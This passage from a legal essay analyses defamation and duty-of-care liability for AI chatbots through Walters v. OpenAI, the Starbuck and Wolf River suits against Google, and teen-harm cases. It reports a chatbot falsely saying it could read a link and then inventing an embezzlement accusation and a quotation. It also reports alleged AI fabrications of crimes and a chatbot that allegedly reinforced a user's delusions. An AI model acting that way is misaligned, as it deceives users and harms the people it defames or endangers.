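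Jane Bambauer treats the mass media comparison as a presumption that a closer relationship with the user could displace. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers owe duties to their clients because the clients rely on their expertise, and a company that offers a specialized medical or legal chatbot might take on a similar duty. Margot Kaminski, reviewing the essay for Jotwell, also describes Jane Bambauer's analogy to parents, which Jane Bambauer herself considers strained. Parents can be liable for failing to supervise a child they should know is likely to do something dangerous. A court applying this analogy to chatbots would focus on what the company does to find and correct recurring errors.

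The presumption suits general questions better than personal ones. A printed guide gives every reader the same description, while a forager who uploads a photograph and asks "Can I eat this?" gets an answer about one mushroom, which is closer to advice. The company still isn't a doctor, but it is harder to say that it only published information.

In an introduction to the essay on Reason, Jane Bambauer concludes that the existing rules could turn out too broad, too narrow, or both, depending on which analogies courts choose. She also expects AI companies to be attractive defendants, because a few rich firms will be producing errors that used to come from millions of separate speakers. Practitioners can be more confident about duty than she is. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* states flatly that companies deploying generative models owe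 a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, including to reputation. In cases of physical injury, *Winter* shows that foreseeability is not always enough to establish a duty.

### Defective products and "breathing space"

In *Bots Behaving Badly*, another article from the symposium, Nina Brown takes product liability further than Volokh does. As Kaminski explains, Brown agrees with Derek Bambauer and Surdeanu that AI developers will almost never have the state of mind that defamation law requires, but she draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that courts should instead ask whether the product was defective. A model's design could be defective if it made defamatory statements likely. Her examples include training the model on data full of falsehoods, favoring sensational content over accurate content, taking no steps to reduce hallucinations, and failing to test the model.

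Strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, would apply only if a chatbot counts as a product. Brown thinks it does, but *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that courts have typically viewed software as a service, and that it is unclear whether they will extend this liability to language models. Kaminski also raises a constitutional problem. Brown's theory would let public figures avoid proving actual malice, but in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats, the Supreme Court required courts to consider the speaker's state of mind in order to protect similar but lawful speech. Kaminski thinks the decision leaves room for Brown's approach but isn't sure the approach would survive. The problem is less serious for Pell, who is a private figure.

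Lidsky and Daves are closer to Derek Bambauer and Surdeanu. They consider some hallucinations even desirable and think defamation law should leave "breathing space" for them. The phrase comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court protected some false statements about public officials because errors are bound to occur in free debate. But Lidsky and Daves still see a use for liability, and would give companies a duty to warn users how common hallucinations are and what risks they carry.

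A duty to warn would protect the forager better than it protects Pell, because the forager can respond to a warning by checking a field guide. Pell never sees the warning, so it helps her only as much as it leads the parent who asked about her to discount the answer.

### Safe harbors for insecure software

Derek Bambauer reasons more like Volokh in his work on security flaws, a different kind of software error, with Melanie Teplinsky, an adjunct law professor at American University. The Biden administration wanted legislation that would make software companies liable for insecure products. *Shields Up For Software* (2023) proposed a general standard of reasonable care, with two lists to make it more predictable.

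The first list would contain best practices, such as encrypting sensitive data. A developer that followed one would have a safe harbor, meaning immunity from liability for that aspect of the program but not for the rest. The second list would contain worst practices, and a developer that used one would be automatically liable. One example is an administrator account with a fixed password that nobody can change. An attacker who learned such a password for equipment at a power plant could alter how the plant operates. Practices on neither list would fall under the ordinary test of reasonable care. The federal cybersecurity agency would update both lists every year.

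In *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*, Derek Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024) accept that security flaws are inevitable ("Simply put, software will never be perfect") and say the law has to decide how good is good enough. A company can be hacked without having been negligent, just as careful drivers can have accidents. They acknowledge that a reasonableness standard produces mistakes in both directions and that design defect cases are slow and expensive. They also expect lawsuits to reveal hard-to-get information about how companies build software.

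This conflicts with the deterrence argument in "Authorbots", which treats the certainty of some errors as a reason why damages are nearly useless. The later articles also accept that some errors are certain, but they predict that liability will still change what developers do. The later position is more convincing, for the reason shown in the numerical example.

The conflict involves only part of "Authorbots". The proposals concern security flaws, not chatbot speech, and Derek Bambauer does not say in his listed publications whether he would apply them to false statements. To justify treating the two differently, he could point out that security experts already agree on many bad practices, and that requiring encryption does not discourage anyone from saying something true. He and Teplinsky also want Congress to tell developers in advance how to avoid liability, which an ordinary libel suit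 does not do.

A version for chatbots therefore has to be inferred. The list of best practices might include checking quotations and running a complaints process that promptly blocks proven falsehoods. The list of worst practices might include ignoring a complaint that the company has confirmed. That would come close to Volokh's notice system, and Derek Bambauer and Teplinsky cite a similar rule in copyright law, which protects online services that remove infringing material after notice. The difficulty would be deciding what belongs on the lists. They admit that even for security, there is a lack of good data on which practices improve code and by how much. A regulator for chatbots would need to know how many false accusations each practice stops and how many true statements it blocks.

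## How the arguments fare in the court cases

Judges have tested some of these theories, but no plaintiff so far has been in exactly Harriet Pell's position. Derek Bambauer does not appear to have commented publicly on any of the suits, so how they match the four situations in "Authorbots" is an inference.

### The invented lawsuit against Mark Walters

*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first known case of its kind to reach a decision, according to The Daily Record (2025). On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, sued Washington state's attorney general, Bob Ferguson. *Walters* arose after Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun news site AmmoLand.com and sat on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in that suit. He had already seen a press release about it.

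OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the exchange from the chat logs. Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint, which ChatGPT summarized accurately. He then started a new conversation and supplied only a link. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. When Riehl entered the link again, it produced a summary anyway, about an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer who had embezzled from the foundation. Riehl asked again whether it could read the link, and this time it said yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters. Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT made one up.

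Walters hosts two national radio shows about gun rights and had never held either post. Riehl, his friend for more than a decade, searched for news of the accusation and found none, then looked up the case number and found that it belonged to an unrelated case. The foundation's head told Riehl the story was "completely made up", and Riehl never published it. The next day he and Walters each entered the same prompts word for word, and the error did not recur.

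Riehl had several warnings that ChatGPT might be wrong. He had twice accepted terms of use that mentioned incorrect output, and a notice under the text box read that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". When he asked about news coverage, ChatGPT also replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the foundation sued.

Walters's case against OpenAI is the first of the four situations, a plain hallucination. No document accused Walters, and nothing in Riehl's prompts suggested embezzlement. Riehl's persistence gave the program an opportunity to invent something, but he supplied none of the content. Derek Bambauer and Surdeanu would therefore probably deny OpenAI protection under Section 230. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in the motion that won the case, and its brief cites only three statutes, all from Georgia.

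### Why OpenAI won

In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the undisputed facts allow only one side to win. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) identifies three independent reasons for the decision: the meaning of the output, the lack of fault and the lack of damages.

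On meaning, Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as a statement of fact. According to the summary of the order in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), she relied heavily on the warnings and on Riehl's admission that he knew the output was false. This puts her closer to Derek Bambauer and Surdeanu than to Volokh, who gives disclaimers little weight. Walters's lawyer had made a point similar to Volokh's in the *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), comparing OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…."

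Cason's ruling is narrower than it first appears because she tied her conclusion to what a user like Riehl knew. A parent who asks about Pell has no copy of the school's accounts to compare with the answer. OpenAI had earlier made a broader argument, suggesting that its output can never really be fact because it is probabilistic, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Riehl testified he had suspected at one point that ChatGPT might be describing some other lawsuit against Walters, from files that were not public. OpenAI argued that no reasonable user could have thought so. But Riehl suspected it even though he was an old friend of Walters, had the real complaint in front of him and had read the warnings. This fits Volokh's argument that a doubtful accusation can do harm.

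The negligence ruling is closer to Volokh's view. Cason compared OpenAI with a reasonable publisher in its position, so the issue was how much care the company took, and it did not matter that the program has no mind. Walters lost because he offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done. He argued instead that releasing a program known to make errors was negligent in itself. Cason answered that this would make a company liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability. "Authorbots" argues that some errors are inevitable. This defeats the claim that nobody may release an imperfect chatbot, but not a claim that a particular company skipped an easy precaution.

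Walters never properly made that second claim. OpenAI's expert, Jules White, wrote that checking the factual accuracy of output as the model generates it is not technically feasible. Volokh's quotation check is a possible reply, since it only has to match words. Riehl had asked for a paragraph from a real document, and ChatGPT made one up. Software that treated the paragraph as a quotation would have found no source for it and could have blocked it. But Walters did not rebut White's evidence, so Cason had no other account of what was feasible.

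In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the internet law scholar Goldman thinks little can be learned from such a weak case, but he sees a problem with measuring care against industry practice. OpenAI leads the industry, so it more or less sets the standard it has to meet, while smaller companies may struggle to match it. The worry about start-ups that Derek Bambauer raises in the Brookings commentaries therefore applies to negligence law even when the defendant wins.

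Cason also found that Walters was a public figure on gun rights and had not shown actual malice. His lawyer had argued that OpenAI plainly knew its program produced falsehoods, and quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as trusting ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Cason ruled that such general knowledge was not enough. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) quotes her finding that nobody at OpenAI "had any way of knowing" that this particular output would probably be false. Volokh's argument and "Authorbots" both suggest that result when nobody has complained to the company, and Walters did not contact OpenAI before he sued.

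Damages were the easiest issue. Walters testified that the output had not harmed him, and he had told friends about the "massive publicity" he got from the suit. A court can presume some damage from a false accusation of crime, but his testimony rebutted that presumption. Georgia law also barred punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction. He would also have been a poor plaintiff under Volokh's design theory, which requires actual injury.

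AEI welcomes the decision because it encourages companies both to warn users and to reduce errors. The negligence ruling does encourage both, but the ruling on meaning gives companies less reason to pay for reducing errors, because they can defeat a claim with warnings.

After the decision, Walters's lawyer said they were considering their options, the ABA Journal reported. A Delaware judge who discussed the decision in July 2026 cited it without mentioning an appeal.

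### Wolf River Electric's lost customers

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Isanti, Minnesota, alleges the kind of harm that Walters disclaimed. Its sales staff noticed canceled contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had backed out after Google searches turned up reports of a settlement between the company and the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River.

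The company and four of its officers sued Google in March 2025. A letter served with the complaint put the losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports. The plaintiffs blame AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. Google linked to many sources for the statements, but the plaintiffs say none of them reported a suit by the attorney general, according to Volokh.

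If the plaintiffs are right, the accusation against Wolf River was also invented, although the links that came with it make it look like a restatement. Google could try to find a page that made the accusation, whether or not the summary linked to it. Such a page would bring the case closer to the second situation in "Authorbots", a genuine restatement, and strengthen Google's claim to immunity.

The links may hurt Google on the question of whether readers would take the statement as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT could not open his document, whereas a homeowner who sees sources beneath a statement has more reason to believe it. These customers allegedly believed it enough to cancel.

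Volokh's theory of negligent design fits this suit better than it fits *Walters*. The plaintiffs claim actual injury, and the missing precaution is easy to describe. Before displaying an accusation, Google would check that at least one linked page contains it. The plaintiffs would still need an expert to show that this check works at Google's scale without blocking too many accurate summaries. They would also have to prove actual malice unless the court treats them as private figures.

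No court had reached those questions by January 2026. Google had moved the case to federal court, but that month Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that it had done so too late and sent the case back to state court in Minnesota.

### Robby Starbuck's complaints to Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, has sued two AI companies. According to The Daily Record, he sued Meta in April 2025 and dropped the suit that August, after the two sides agreed to work together on reducing political bias and false content. The case therefore produced no ruling for other courts to follow.

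On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss Robert Starbuck's October 2025 suit against Google (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). A Delaware judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win.

Starbuck alleges that he complained to Google repeatedly. In December 2023, he tagged Google and its chief executive in a post on X about falsehoods from Bard, the company's chatbot at the time. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. In the summer of 2025, he sent two letters that reached Google's legal department. The suit covers 22 statements that Google's AI allegedly generated after those letters, including that he had been accused of raping a minor and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend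 that any of them is true.

Google says that Starbuck deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate, and that he "fails to name a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). Starbuck says the tools invented accusations against him, some with invented sources. Google's account would put the case in the situation that "Authorbots" leaves open, in which the user's prompt brings out the libel. But if Starbuck typed the prompts and nobody else read the answers, Google needs no immunity, because it published nothing to a third person.

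Adams inferred that other people had seen the statements. Starbuck said that two people had approached him about claims from Google's AI. He also said that the AI had produced an admission that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was treating the program as unreliable about him but reliable about itself. The number is nearly worthless as evidence, since a program that can make up a criminal record can also make up a user count. Adams held only that the number might be true. The judge treated another alleged admission, that Google had engineered its AI to damage political opponents, the same way.

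The letters are a better basis for the claim. Adams reasoned that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible, who might then have done nothing. Proof of that would support a finding of actual malice. This reasoning is very close to Volokh's notice theory, though Adams based it on older libel cases and did not cite him.

The letters were not before the court, however, and their contents will matter. Volokh would require notice of a specific falsehood. Starbuck's first complaint, in 2023, concerned an alleged tie to a white supremacist, which is not among the 22 statements. Blocking that claim would not have stopped a new claim about a shooting. A filter would have been more useful against repeated claims. The accusation that Starbuck took part in the January 6 Capitol riot appears four times on his list, all within two weeks in August 2025. If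 the letters mentioned it, Google will struggle to explain the later repetitions.

Google relied heavily on *Walters*, but Adams did not find it helpful. Cason had decided *Walters* after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas Adams had no record of which users saw which warnings. Delaware law also doesn't require that a reader believed the accusation. Warnings are therefore less useful to companies than *Walters* suggested. A company may still win with a defense that depends on what each reader saw, but it can't use that defense to end a suit early.

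Users may matter more in cases about images. In January 2026, a woman filed a class action against xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok had made sexualized images from photos she had posted on X. Quinn Emanuel reports that she claims defamation because the images gave the false impression that someone had photographed her that way. A user who asked for such an image would share responsibility for it under the reasoning in "Authorbots". But Grok made the image, so the words "in part" in Section 230 would still count against xAI.

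### Garcia v. Character Technologies and the duty of care

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had become obsessed with one of the company's chatbots, which played the character Daenerys Targaryen. In May 2025, Judge Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed almost all of Garcia's claims to continue.

The company had invoked the First Amendment. Conway accepted that it could assert its users' rights but declined to treat chatbot output as speech at that stage, because the company had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" qualify. *The Listener's First Amendment* stresses that this was a response to the arguments in one motion and not a general holding. Conway also let the claims for defective design and failure to warn proceed without holding that the chatbot is a product. The outcome so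 far is closer to *Lemmon* than to *Winter*.

Jane Bambauer called the opinion important in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*. The mass media presumption in her earlier essay is less favorable to Garcia, who would have to explain why the company owed her son more than a novelist owes a reader. Garcia could answer that the chatbot replied to her son individually. The exception for professional advice fits the case badly because a fantasy character offers no expertise. The analogy to a parent's duty of supervision fits better, and would focus the case on what the company knew about young users' attachments and what it did about them.

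Conway's hesitation to treat AI output as speech also fits poorly with *Walters*, where Cason applied the First Amendment's actual malice rule to ChatGPT's output much as she would have applied it to a newspaper article. If output is not speech, it is harder to explain why a public figure suing over it should have to prove actual malice.

No appeals court will resolve the conflict in Garcia's case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants had also settled four related cases.

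Newer suits raise the question of duty again. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in April 2026, the *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a user's delusions, rated him "level 10 in sanity" when his family wanted him to see a professional, and made him more dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI's automated safety system had detected a problem by August 2025.

If the plaintiff proves that last allegation, the comparison with *Winter* becomes weaker, because OpenAI would have had a warning about one particular user, whereas the publisher of a mushroom guide doesn't know which reader is about to eat the wrong mushroom. Such knowledge matters under both Volokh's notice theory and Jane Bambauer's parental analogy. But a company could avoid acquiring it by monitoring less, and a court that finds a duty here would have to make sure it doesn't reward that choice.

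Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and Altman. Rinkerman (2026) describes the suit as the first of its kind by a state.

### The missing Section 230 defense

None of the rulings in *Walters*, *Starbuck* or *Garcia* decides whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot generates, so the main legal argument of "Authorbots" is still untested in these cases. Google's motion against Starbuck was about publication, actual malice and damages, and Adams never mentions the statute.

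The companies have not explained this choice in the rulings or briefs. One likely reason is that the defense is weak on these facts. Walters, Wolf River and Starbuck all sued over accusations that they say the software invented, and even Derek Bambauer and Surdeanu would probably leave such accusations unprotected. A company might also prefer to win on fault or damages rather than risk a ruling that the statute does not cover its main product.

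*Walters* does support the concern about cost in Derek Bambauer's Brookings commentaries. OpenAI filed three motions to dismiss, none of which ended the case, and then went through discovery. OpenAI took almost two years to defeat a plaintiff who admitted he had suffered no harm, and Goldman counted at least six defense lawyers from three firms. But even by the reasoning of "Authorbots", Section 230 would probably not have spared OpenAI this expense.
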